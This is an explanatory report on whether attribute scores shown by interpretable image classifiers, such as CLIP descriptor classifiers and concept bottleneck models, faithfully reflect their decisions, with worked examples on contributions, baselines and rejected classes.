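# Whether attribute scores give the real reasons for an image classifier's decisions

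## How attribute-scoring classifiers work and what a faithful reason is

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as a list of bird species. It is usually a neural network that turns the pixels into hundreds or thousands of numbers and then turns those numbers into a class. The numbers have no agreed meaning, so they don't give a user a readable explanation of the label. An attribute-scoring classifier first scores the image for describable visual properties, such as "striped" or "has a hooked beak", and then computes the class from those scores. It shows the user the scores as the reasons for its choice. Many papers call such a property a concept, but this report calls it an attribute. An attribute score is the number that the classifier gives one attribute for one image.

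*Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (Menon and Vondrick, 2022) describes a classifier of this kind. The paper's project page (2023) lists the classifier's scores for a photograph that it labels "breakfast burrito". Those scores are shown below beside the scores for ceviche, a rejected class, whose entries are abbreviated.

| Breakfast burrito | Score | Ceviche | Score |
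|---|---|---|---|
| eggs | 32.2 | onions, peppers and cilantro | 28.7 |
| a flour tortilla | 31.8 | a dish of seafood | 28.5 |
| vegetables | 31.5 | avocado, lime or chili garnish | 28.2 |
| salsa | 31.4 | fish, shrimp or squid | 28.0 |
| hot sauce | 31.1 | citrus marinade | 27.6 |
| meat | 31.0 | | |
| cheese | 30.7 | | |
| **mean** | **31.4** | **mean** | **28.2** |

Menon and Vondrick draw such scores as bar charts, with blue bars for the chosen class and red bars for a rejected one. Anyone who offers the chart as an explanation is claiming that the classifier chose "breakfast burrito" because it detected eggs, a tortilla and the other attributes in the picture, and that it rejected ceviche because it detected seafood and citrus less strongly.

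The scores are a little odd under that reading. All seven burrito scores lie within 1.5 points of each other, and the lowest (cheese) is two points above the highest ceviche score, although onions and peppers are also common in burritos. The way the classifier computes a score probably explains part of this.

### CLIP similarity and the descriptor classifier

The scores come from CLIP, an OpenAI model with one half that turns an image into a vector and another that turns a text into a vector in the same space. Both vectors have length one, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 if they point in nearly the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the training. Each step takes a batch of N images with their N captions, computes all N × N similarities, then raises the N similarities between an image and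 its own caption and lowers the others. The only supervision is which caption came with which image. The training includes no check of whether a picture contains eggs, for example, so a text can score highly simply because it resembles the captions that tend to accompany similar pictures.

To classify an image without further training, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compared it with one text per class. A typical text is "A photo of a" followed by the class name. They multiplied each cosine by a constant, the temperature, and passed the results through a softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities:

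p(c | x) = exp(τ · cos(x, t_c)) / Σ exp(τ · cos(x, t_k)), summed over all classes k

Here x is the image vector, t_c the text vector of class c and τ the temperature, which is usually 100. The scores in the table look like cosines multiplied by 100. If they are, the gap of 3.2 points between burrito and ceviche is only 0.03 in cosine. A softmax would still turn that gap into odds of about 25 to 1, so small differences between bars can have a large effect on the class probabilities.

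Menon and Vondrick replaced the single text per class with several descriptors, short texts that each name an attribute of the class. They got these from GPT-3, a large language model, by asking it for useful features for distinguishing the class in a photo. The result is a descriptor classifier, and its class score is

s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) · Σ φ(d, x), summed over the descriptors d in D(c)

where D(c) is the set of descriptors of class c, |D(c)| is their number, and φ(d, x) is the match between descriptor d and image x. Menon and Vondrick introduce φ as a log probability that the descriptor applies to the image, and then use CLIP similarity for it. CLIP similarity is a different quantity, since no step in its training calibrates it to the chance that an attribute is present. The sum lets a class win even if the image lacks some of its descriptors, and the division puts classes with long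 and short lists on one footing. The classifier picks the class with the highest s.

The text that goes into φ contains the class name as well as the descriptor shown on the bar. Menon and Vondrick use the form "{category_name} which (is/has/etc) {descriptor}", so the bar marked "eggs" would be the similarity between the photograph and "breakfast burrito which has eggs". They include the class name because a descriptor needs it to make sense. A "long tail" on a mouse, for example, is shorter than a "short tail" on an elephant. But the class name is then part of the text behind every bar for that class, which would explain why the burrito scores are so similar. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that every method of this family it evaluates also includes the class name, and warns that this makes the quality of the descriptors hard to isolate.

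The average of an image vector's dot products with several text vectors equals its dot product with the average of those text vectors. A program could therefore replace the seven descriptors for "breakfast burrito" with a single averaged vector and still assign every photograph the same class as before, provided it did not rescale the average to length one. The seven bars split the class score exactly, but the decision does not have to pass through them as separate steps.

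Menon and Vondrick report that, with one of the smaller CLIP models, the method raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, to 63.0%, from 58.5% for CLIP with class names alone. With the same model, the gain was only 0.6 points on CUB, a data set of 200 bird species. They attribute the small gain to GPT-3 not knowing enough niche detail about birds.

### Concept bottleneck models

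Two years earlier, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, had produced a similar display through training. A concept bottleneck model has the form f(g(x)), where g maps the image x to k attribute scores and f, the class layer, maps those scores to a class. It is called a bottleneck because f receives only the attribute scores and no other information about the image. Training such a model requires images labeled with both their class and their attributes.

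CUB has both. It contains 11,788 photographs, and annotators marked each for 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy, kept 112 attributes, and settled each by majority vote within a species: if annotators marked black wings on more than half of the crow photographs, every crow counts as having black wings. An attribute label thus describes the species, and a particular photograph may not show the attribute at all. For CUB they made f a single linear layer, in which the score of class c is

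score(c) = b_c + Σ w_cj · a_j, summed over the attributes j

with a_j the score of attribute j, w_cj the weight that class c gives it, and b_c a constant for the class.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. An independent model fits f to the true attribute labels and g to the images, separately. A sequential model fits g first, then fits f to the scores g produces. A joint model fits both at once, on a weighted sum of the class error and the attribute error. The species error on CUB was 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 19.9% for the joint model, against 17.5% for an ordinary network without attributes. Attribute error stayed between 3.1% and 3.4%. The joint model has a lower species error than the other two because it can adjust the attribute scores in whatever way helps to predict the species, but this can also put class information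 into a score that has nothing to do with the named attribute. Researchers call this leakage.

Few image collections have attribute labels, so later designs don't require them for the images to be classified. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) start with a trained network and freeze it. For each attribute j, they collect images that show it and images that do not, which can come from an unrelated data set, and fit a linear boundary between the two groups in the network's internal space. The vector c_j, perpendicular to that boundary, represents the attribute. An image's attribute score is its position along c_j, ⟨h(x), c_j⟩ / ‖c_j‖², where h(x) is the network's internal vector for the image. Where no labelled images exist, they use CLIP's text vector for a word such as "stripes" as c_j and CLIP's image encoder as the frozen network. A sparse linear layer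 then predicts the class from the attribute scores. A penalty during training drives most of its weights to zero, so each class depends on few attributes.

With labelled attributes, the post-hoc model reached 58.8% accuracy on CUB, close to the original network's 61.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday things, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid version, in which a second predictor works directly from the network's internal vector and adds its output to the class scores. The hybrid reached 68.0% on CIFAR-100. They report that the second predictor changes the answer only where the attribute-based one is wrong, though they allow that it may dominate if there are too few attributes for the task. A chart of attribute scores does not show the second predictor's contribution, which is 16 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100.

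In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) removed human labelling. They generate attributes with GPT-3, then delete any whose text is too similar to a class name, because an explanation that repeats the answer would be useless. The descriptor classifier, by contrast, includes the class name in every text. Next they train a linear map from a frozen network to the attribute scores, using CLIP's outputs in place of human labels, so that each score rises and falls across the training images with CLIP's measure of the similarity between the image and the attribute's text. They drop attributes for which the match is poor. The class layer keeps between 25 and 35 nonzero weights per class, and on ImageNet the model is about four points less accurate than the unrestricted network (72.0% against 76.1%).

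### Faithful and plausible explanations

Menon and Vondrick call their classifier "explainable by construction" because it cannot reach a class without computing the descriptor similarities. They add that the same scores show why a class was not selected, as with an airliner that plain CLIP mistook for an albatross. They also make the stronger claim that one can know an image was labeled "tiger" because of its stripes and not its tail. Oikarinen and colleagues make much the same argument based on their linear class layer, which lets them break down each decision without approximation.

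Both contrast this approach with explanations made after the fact. A heat map that marks the "important" pixels of an image comes from a separate calculation on a finished decision, and Menon and Vondrick point out that one may doubt how well it reflects the decision process. Their own model computes the scores first and bases the decision on them. The scores do produce the decision, but this doesn't show that the words beside them are accurate, since the same computation would run unchanged if someone relabelled every score.

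*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. The paper is about language-processing systems, but the distinction also applies to image classifiers. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, or, for a list of reasons, if those reasons determined the decision. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper's example is a model with an attached text generator trained to imitate human-written explanations. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing ties them to the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

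Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that anyone who calls a model "explainable by construction" must verify that claim with the same tests as any other explanation. They cite attention, a component of language models whose weights researchers had treated as built-in explanations until later experiments cast doubt on them. They also argue that human ratings of an explanation cannot test faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not test it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because nicer-looking explanations go with correct answers, even though none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer.

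Papers on attribute-scoring classifiers use "faithful" in several different senses. For Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, the part of the model that produces attribute scores is faithful if it predicts the true attributes with the least possible expected error on the images of the task. They say this differs from the notions in work on leakage. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses "decision faithfulness" to mean that the attributes with the largest contributions are enough to preserve the model's predictions and necessary for them. On CUB, the model kept its full accuracy of 76.5% when it used only the top five attributes for each image. That result is about which scores matter to the output, and it would hold even if the attribute names were wrong. *CBX-Bench* (2026) has a rating scale whose top mark goes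 to a "highly faithful, coherent explanation a domain expert would find convincing", so its use of the word also includes plausibility. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, avoids the word for his own measures, which separate how accurate the attribute scores are from how well the class prediction improves when someone corrects them.

The definitions of Schmalwasser and colleagues and of *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* each seem to capture half of what a user needs. If a chart lists "red head" as a reason, the score has to be about red heads and must have influenced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg might object to the half that requires true labels. They advise against using human-provided labels to test faithfulness, because such labels reflect people's ideas of what the model ought to do. That advice makes sense for class labels,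 since a wrong answer needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does. But an attribute name is a claim about the picture, and somebody has to look at the picture to check it.

### Three questions to put to an explanation

A user who wants to know whether the chart gives the real reasons can split the matter into three questions:

1. Do the displayed scores add up to the decision?
2. Does each score measure the attribute it names?
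3. Would the decision change if that attribute changed in the picture?

Whether the scores add up depends mostly on the design. The descriptor classifier passes, which readers can check by averaging the columns of the burrito table. A concept bottleneck model with one number per attribute and a linear class layer also passes, provided that the user gets the weights and all the scores. The hybrid post-hoc model fails because part of the class score never passes through an attribute. Espinosa Zarlenga describes a more general arrangement in which the model holds a vector for each attribute, the class layer reads the vectors, and the user sees one number computed from each. Two different vectors can then give the same displayed score but change the class score in different directions. Concept embedding models have this structure, and Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where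 Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, could not reconstruct such models' predictions from the displayed scores.

The obvious way to test whether a score measures its attribute is to compare scores with attribute labels on new images. Koh and colleagues use this check, with the caveat that a model relying on accidental regularities can still do well if the test images share them. This risk is considerable on CUB, where every photograph of a species has the same labels after the majority vote. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a model could therefore recognise the species, look up its attributes, and reach 100% accuracy without examining any of those attributes in the image.

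Koh and colleagues change a predicted attribute score inside the model and observe how the class prediction changes. This is easy to confuse with testing what would happen if the attribute changed in the picture, but they state that they intervene on the predicted score, "not on that concept in reality". Their test supports claims such as "if the model had given a lower score for a narrow joint space, it would not have predicted severe arthritis". If the class layer is linear, the effect on the class score can be calculated without running the test, by multiplying the weight by the change in the attribute score. Testing whether the joint space itself matters requires altering the x-ray, or finding one that differs only in that respect, and running the whole model again.

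A small invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a classifier tells woodpeckers from gulls by two attributes, "chisel-shaped beak" and "webbed feet", and computes

woodpecker = beak score − feet score
gull = feet score − beak score

In the training photographs, every woodpecker clings to a tree trunk and every gull stands by the sea. The network has learned to base the beak score on the amount of bark in the picture and the feet score on the amount of water. A new photograph of a woodpecker on a trunk gets 0.9 for the beak and 0.1 for the feet, so woodpecker wins by 0.8 to −0.8. The chart adds up exactly and would look right to a birdwatcher. But if someone paints out the beak, the beak score stays at 0.9 and the answer stays "woodpecker", and if someone pastes the same bird onto a beach, the answer becomes "gull". Checking the scores against attribute labels would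 not have exposed this if the test photographs had the same backgrounds.

Milder versions occur in real models. Saralajew and colleagues trained a model on species-level labels and found that its attribute scores for a bird's body, wings and tail relied on the head. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed the class name from each of the descriptor classifier's texts but kept the descriptors, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.5% to 15.5%. The scores added up to the decision both with and without the class names.

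A "no" to the question about the picture is not always a fault. A classifier that detects cheese well should still recognize a burrito without it, because six other descriptors support that answer. A fairer test is whether removing the cheese lowers the class score by roughly the amount shown for cheese in the chart. This makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg think it should be in general. They consider a strictly faithful explanation unlikely to be found, and ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given group of inputs. Attribute scores have to be graded one attribute at a time, since the same classifier may measure "red head" well and "long tail" hardly at all.

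## Working out how much each attribute contributed

An attribute's contribution is the amount it adds to a class score. In a concept bottleneck model with a linear class layer, this is the attribute score multiplied by the weight that the class gives the attribute. Oikarinen and colleagues explain single decisions this way. So do Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, who train a similar model on attribute labels from an object detector. Anyone who has the scores and the weights can do the calculation:

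1. List the attribute scores for the image, on the scale that the class layer uses.
2. Multiply each score by its weight for the class in question.
3. Sort the products by size, ignoring their signs.
4. Add up the products that the chart will not display, and give the sum a line of its own.

The products and the class's constant, b_c, should add up to the class score. If they don't, the attribute scores are probably on the wrong scale, or part of the class score comes from something other than the attributes.

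Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "zebra". The program has normalised the attribute scores by subtracting each attribute's average over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. A score of 0 is therefore average, and a score of 2.0 is two standard deviations above average. The numbers in this example are invented, and the constant is zero.

| Attribute | Score | Weight for "zebra" | Contribution |
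|---|---|---|---|
| tusks | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| hooves | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| striped | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 300 other attributes | | | 1.1 |
| **class score** | | | **3.4** |

Stripes contributed the least of the three attributes, even though "striped" would be at the top of a chart of scores. The low score for tusks contributed the most, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. The three named attributes account for 2.3 of the 3.4 points, or 68%.

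A weight of 0.3 for stripes may look wrong for a zebra, possibly because another attribute, such as "black and white coat", gives much the same information. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, note that when the inputs of a linear model are correlated, different sets of weights can be equally accurate. Contributions therefore describe one trained model, and another equally accurate model may produce different contributions for the same photograph. Oikarinen and colleagues saw this when they had GPT-3 generate the attributes for their ImageNet model a second time. Accuracy barely changed (71.89%, against an average of 71.95%), but the attributes and contributions behind individual decisions changed noticeably.

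Oikarinen and colleagues would label the tusk bar "NOT tusks". In one of their examples, the bird model recognises a red-headed woodpecker mainly by "a red head", and the low score for "a rosy breast" also adds to the class score. Srivastava and colleagues found that 23.1% of the five largest contributions for each CUB image came from negative scores in Oikarinen and colleagues' model, against 0.56% in their own. In diagrams of the class layer, "NOT" has a different meaning and marks a negative weight, so "NOT tusks" there means that tusks count against the class whatever the photograph shows.

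Multiplying an attribute's score by its weight gives its exact contribution only if the class layer is linear. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) argue that the true relation between attributes and class scores usually isn't linear, and they replace the linear layer with decision trees. With trees, stripes might count only when the hoof score is also high, so stripes have no single weight to multiply by. Chen and colleagues describe the usual substitute, the Shapley value, which averages the change in the output from adding one attribute to every possible group of the others.

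### Contributions in a descriptor average

The descriptor classifier's average is also a linear class layer, in which every descriptor of a class has the weight 1/|D(c)|. "Breakfast burrito" has seven descriptors, so "eggs", with a similarity of 32.2, contributes 32.2 / 7 = 4.60 to the class score of 31.4. "Cheese", which has the lowest similarity of the seven at 30.7, contributes 4.39. If the chart shows all seven contributions, they add up to the class score with no remainder.

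Menon and Vondrick advise the user to look for descriptors with high raw similarity. This gives the right order within one class, since all the weights are equal, but it can mislead when the user compares descriptors across classes. Ceviche has five descriptors, so "onions, peppers and cilantro" contributes 28.7 / 5 = 5.74 to the ceviche score. That is more than eggs contribute to the burrito score, although the bar for onions is shorter.

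The burrito contributions are also nearly identical, at 14.0% to 14.7% of the total each. Taken literally, this means that each attribute, such as the eggs or the cheese, accounts for about one-seventh of the decision. The user learns little from this because the calculation measures every bar from zero, and a similarity of zero has no special significance here. A photograph of a plain tortilla would probably still score well above zero on "breakfast burrito which has eggs", because the text names the dish.

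### The choice of baseline

Chen and colleagues accept that, in a linear model, weight times value is exactly what an input contributed, but add that this implicitly compares the input with zero, which may be an arbitrary value. In their example, a linear model uses a person's height, body weight and gender. If the data code men as 0, being male contributes nothing to the prediction for a man. If the data code men as 1, and the model's weights and constant change to keep the predictions the same, being male contributes −10.

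Attribute scores have the same problem. Suppose the raw tusk score for the zebra photograph is 0.2, and raw tusk scores across the training images have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The normalised score is (0.2 − 0.5) / 0.2 = −1.5, as in the table. A programmer can rewrite the classifier to take the raw score instead. The weight becomes −0.6 / 0.2 = −3, and the constant rises by 1.5 because the program no longer subtracts the mean.

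| | Tusk score | Weight | Contribution of tusks | Constant | Everything else | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | −1.5 | −0.6 | +0.9 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Raw | 0.2 | −3 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Both rows describe the same classifier, and each photograph's class score is the same whichever baseline is used. But the tusk score is the largest reason for "zebra" in the first row and a reason against it in the second. Both rows are correct, because this photograph gains 0.9 points from its tusk score compared with an average training image and loses 0.6 compared with an image whose raw tusk score is zero. If a chart omits the baseline, users can't tell which comparison it makes.

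The general formula for a contribution is

contribution of attribute j to class c = w_cj · (a_j − m_j)

where m_j is the baseline score. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French review of explanation methods for insurance, gives this formula with m_j as the average, and shows that the contributions then sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. With normalised scores, the constant b_c is therefore the class's average score over the training images, and the bars explain how far this image departs from it.

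*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) treats setting an input to zero as the accurate way to leave it out of a linear model, since its term then vanishes from the sum. Replacing the zeros with 100 random points between 0 and 10 drastically changed the contributions for the same simple model. The arithmetic is right, but what a zero score means in the picture depends on how someone scaled the attribute. The average seems a better default for attribute scores, because contributions measured from it stay the same when someone rescales an attribute or reverses its coding. Chen and colleagues also consider the average a reasonable choice for linear models.

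They also list drawbacks. The average of a yes-or-no attribute, such as half male and half female, describes no actual case. "Below average" is also easy to misread as "absent". Srivastava and colleagues, for example, take a negative normalised score to mean that the attribute does not appear in the image. Suppose nearly all the training images show wings, and the wing score has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A bird that scores 0.8 then has a normalised score of −2, and its chart would list "NOT wings" even though the raw score suggests that wings are present.

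The descriptor classifier needs a baseline more than most, since its raw bars differ so little. A user could calculate each text's average similarity to a set of reference photographs and subtract that from its similarity to this photograph. Suppose the averages were 24.0 for the egg text and 29.0 for the tortilla text. Eggs would then contribute (32.2 − 24.0) / 7 = 1.17 and the tortilla (31.8 − 29.0) / 7 = 0.40, compared with raw figures of 4.60 and 4.54. With all of ImageNet as the reference set, the contributions would measure what separates this photograph from pictures in general, rather than from other food, which would require a reference set of food photographs.

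### The part that a chart leaves out

Most charts show only the largest contributions, often five. The rest may be negligible or may together outweigh those shown, and a user can't tell which unless the chart includes a line for their total. Srivastava and colleagues print such a line, "Sum of other concepts", for their own model and for several earlier ones, including Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free model and LaBo, which uses CLIP to score images on a large set of attributes. The shares below are calculated from the printed figures for four bird photographs.

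| Model and photograph | Sum of the five displayed | Sum of the others | Displayed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, bobolink | 6.59 | 0.03 | 99.5% |
| Label-free model, photograph A | 7.10 | 4.22 | 63% |
| Label-free model, photograph B | 7.18 | 5.12 | 58% |
| Label-free model, photograph C | 5.50 | 5.53 | 50% |
| LaBo, photograph A | 0.10 | 41.25 | 0.2% |

The bobolink explanation is nearly complete, and one attribute, "black v on the back", supplies 4.30 of its 6.62 points. For photograph C, the label-free model's five reasons make up only half of the total. They are listed in order of size and the smallest is 0.76, so at least eight more attributes must have contributed to the other half.

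LaBo gives five reasons for photograph A, at 0.02 each, including "beautiful bird with a brightly colored body". By the same reasoning, the remainder must come from more than 1,600 other attributes. Srivastava and colleagues put the usual share of LaBo's top five below 0.01%, which is lower than their printed example gives. At either figure, those five phrases are not the reasons for the decision in any useful sense.

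Large models can have the same problem when training doesn't push most of the weights to zero. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a version of their ImageNet model without this penalty on the weights and printed its explanation for a photograph of a toy poodle. The model chose "miniature poodle" with 96% confidence and a class score of 25.29. The constant was only −0.05, and the "Sum of 4512 other features" made up almost all of the score. The ten attributes listed by name included "a ram" and "a marshmallow". They call this version practically uninterpretable, although it was about two points more accurate than the sparse one.

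A remainder can also be negative. Srivastava and colleagues print explanations from LM4CV, another model that takes its attributes from a language model. For photograph C, the largest contribution shown is +141.48, from "long, straight orange bill", and the undisplayed attributes sum to −257.02. A percentage of the total makes little sense here, because large positive and negative amounts cancel. Amounts could also cancel within a small remainder. The 1.1 points from the zebra classifier's 300 other attributes might be the sum of +6.1 and −5.0, in which case the three named attributes would be a minor part of the calculation.

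De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, avoid the cancellation by ignoring signs. For each image and class, they sort the contributions by absolute size and count how many, starting with the largest, are needed to reach 95% of the total absolute size. They report the average count as the "number of contributing concepts". This differs from counting nonzero weights because a class may need many attributes overall (a pineapple can be peeled or growing in a field), while each photograph uses only a few. In the zebra example, if the 300 other attributes each contributed the same small positive amount, the three named ones would cover 68% of the total, but reaching 95% would take 257 attributes.

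Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether five attributes per class are enough to reproduce the models' decisions, by deleting all but the five largest weights for each CUB class and running the models again. The decision changed for 49% of images with the label-free model, 81% with LaBo and 98% with LM4CV, but for only 0.12% with their own model. That low figure was almost guaranteed, because they had already limited their model to an average of five weights per class. The other figures are a serious warning about charts that show only the top five attributes, but they don't measure exactly what such a chart omits. The test keeps the same five attributes for every image of a class, whereas a chart shows the five that contributed most to one image, and an attribute with a large weight may score near zero in a given photograph.

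### What a display should include

The user needs to see each attribute's score, weight and contribution side by side. Published explanations tend to show only two of the three. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) shows scores and contributions for CUB photographs in tables, and *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) shows the five largest contributions with their weights. With all three, a user can see whether an attribute matters because the image has an unusual score for it or because it has a large weight for that class.

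The chart should also name the baseline ("compared with the average training image") and give the constant. For the remainder, it should give the number of attributes included and separate totals for the positive and negative contributions, so that readers can see how much they cancel out. For a descriptor classifier, it should also give the number of descriptors for each class and identify the reference photographs used to calculate the averages. Even then, the bars account for only one class's score, and the classifier's choice also depends on how much the same attributes added to the other classes' scores.

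Simplifying the chart can remove the main reason. For a study with paid raters, Oikarinen and colleagues reduced each explanation to the names of five attributes, without numbers, and left out any with a negative score or weight. The zebra explanation in that format would list hooves and stripes but not tusks, which contributed more than either.

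## Reading why another class was rejected

A user may want to know why a classifier rejected a particular class. Menon and Vondrick give the example of a photograph of an airliner that CLIP labels "albatross" when it uses only class names. Their descriptor classifier labels the same photograph "airliner", and they show its scores for the albatross descriptors as red bars. They write that the model disregards albatross because it "cannot identify features similar to a bird".

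According to this explanation, the albatross scores are low because the picture has no bird-like features, and these low scores made the classifier reject albatross. Both claims could be true here, since the picture does show an aircraft, but the red bars don't establish either. They also can't explain CLIP's original mistake, because CLIP doesn't compute descriptor scores when it uses class names alone.

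### What a low score can mean

If "webbed feet" is one of the albatross descriptors, the classifier compares the photograph with the text "albatross which has webbed feet". A low score for that text can have at least four causes.

| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute is absent | The picture shows an aircraft | Look at the picture |
| Something hides the attribute | An albatross sits on the water with its feet below the surface | Look for the rest of the bird |
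| CLIP can't detect the attribute | The feet are in plain view | Compare scores for photographs with and without visible webbed feet |
| The whole text fits badly | The word "albatross" suits the picture so poorly that any attribute after it would score low | Score the word "albatross" alone |

Menon and Vondrick expect a descriptor to score lower when the attribute is hidden in an image of the class. But the bar for webbed feet could be as short for a swimming albatross as for an airliner, and the user can't tell from the chart whether the feet are hidden or absent.

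They also found descriptors that don't work as intended with CLIP. GPT-3 listed the taste and smell of jackfruit, which no photograph can show. The text "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" matched stock photos of jaguars better than photographs of stocky jaguars. A low score for that descriptor might only mean that the picture doesn't look like a stock photo.

A score can also be right about the picture and still be a poor reason for rejecting the class. For "Vespa", which in ImageNet means the scooter, GPT-3 described a wasp, because *vespa* is the Italian word for one. A photograph of a scooter would correctly score low on those descriptors. For "wedding", GPT-3 mostly described the groom as wearing a tuxedo. Menon and Vondrick collected ten photographs from each of four other wedding traditions (Western African, Chinese, Japanese and Northern Indian) and wrote a descriptor list for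 each, replacing the tuxedo with clothes such as a dashiki or a kimono. When they let any of the lists count for "wedding", accuracy on these photographs improved significantly. With the original list, the missing tuxedo could have been part of the real reason "wedding" was rejected, even though it is a bad reason to reject it.

### Whether the albatross descriptors did anything

The word "albatross" is part of every text behind the red bars, so the user needs to know what the descriptors add to it. Suppose the airliner photograph gets these similarities, which are invented:

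| | Airliner | Albatross |
|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Average over the descriptors | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Change | +0.05 | 0 |

With names alone, albatross scores 0.01 higher than airliner, which reproduces CLIP's mistake. With descriptors, airliner scores 0.04 higher, which gives it odds of about 55 to 1 at the usual temperature of 100. But the albatross descriptors add nothing to the rejection. Replacing them all with the bare name would leave the albatross score at 0.22 and airliner's lead at 0.04. The answer changed only because the airliner descriptors fit the picture better than the word "airliner" does. If missing bird features had counted against albatross, its average would have fallen below the score for its name, to 0.18 for example.

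The bare class name is an imperfect baseline, because adding any words to a text may change its similarity to the picture. The name followed by irrelevant words might be a fairer one. Still, Gare and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when they removed the class names, which suggests that much of each bar comes from the name.

Like the contributions in the previous section, a similarity of 0.22 is low or high only compared with the same text's scores on other photographs. Suppose "albatross which has webbed feet" averages 0.30 on photographs of albatrosses and 0.20 on photographs without birds, where the standard deviation is 0.01. The airliner's 0.22 is then far too low for an albatross, but two standard deviations above the average for a photograph without a bird. Perhaps the sky and the long pale wings raised it. Rejecting albatross would be reasonable on these figures, but it would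 be false to say that the classifier found nothing bird-like.

Readers can't match the red bars to the blue bars either. If "jet engines" is on the airliner list and "webbed feet" is on the albatross list, the classifier never computes how well jet engines fit an albatross. It only compares the two averages. Even a descriptor on both lists doesn't solve this. GPT-3 gave "cash register" for both "shoe store" and "barber shop", which the classifier turns into "shoe store which has a cash register" and "barber shop which has a cash register". The photograph and the descriptor are the same in both cases, so any difference between the two scores can only come from the names of the shops.

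### Reading the rejection from the margin

Two classes are much easier to compare if the classifier scores one list of attributes, once per image and without class names, and uses those scores for every class. Concept bottleneck models do this. With a linear class layer, the comparison between the chosen class p and a foil q (the alternative that the user asks about) is a subtraction:

margin(p, q) = score(p) − score(q) = (b_p − b_q) + Σ (w_pj − w_qj) · a_j, summed over the attributes j

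Here a_j is the score of attribute j, and w_pj and w_qj are its weights for the two classes. Each term of the sum is one attribute's contribution to the margin, positive if it favours the chosen class and negative if it favours the foil.

The invented zebra from the previous section shows how much this can change an explanation. The table adds weights for two foils, with all constants at zero.

| Attribute | Score | Zebra weight | Horse weight | Elephant weight | Zebra over horse | Zebra over elephant |
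|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tusks | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.7 |
| hooves | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| striped | 2.0 | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 300 other attributes | | | | | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| **margin** | | | | | **2.4** | **5.0** |

The low tusk score made the largest single contribution to the zebra score, but it doesn't help separate zebra from horse, since both classes give tusks the same weight. Stripes contributed the least of the three named attributes to the zebra score, but without them the margin between zebra and horse would be −0.2 and the classifier would answer "horse". After a softmax, the odds of zebra against horse are e to the power of the margin, or about 11 to 1, and the stripes alone multiply those odds by 13.

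The classifier rejected "horse" because the picture shows stripes. A chart of the horse's own attributes, drawn like the red bars, would miss this. It would show hooves with the same contribution as for the zebra, and it would probably leave out stripes.

There is also a mathematical reason for using the margin. Suppose a programmer adds 1.0 to the tusk weight of every class. Every class score then changes by the same amount (−1.5 for this photograph), so each photograph keeps its class and its probabilities. But the zebra's tusk weight is now 0.4 instead of −0.6, and tusks contribute −0.6 to its score instead of +0.9. The largest reason for "zebra" has become a reason against it. The margin contributions stay at 0 and 2.7, because the addition cancels. For any amount v_j added to all classes,

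(w_pj + v_j) − (w_qj + v_j) = w_pj − w_qj

Class labels in the training data can't favour one of these versions over another, because all of them give the same probabilities. Something else has to pick one, and in sparse models it is the penalty on the weights. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, the cheapest version is the one in which the median weight of each attribute across the classes is zero. Contributions to a single class in such a model therefore compare it, roughly, with a typical class. That may be what a user wants to know about a zebra in general, but it doesn't answer a question about elephants. (The choice of baseline is a separate matter, and it can reverse the sign of a margin contribution too.)

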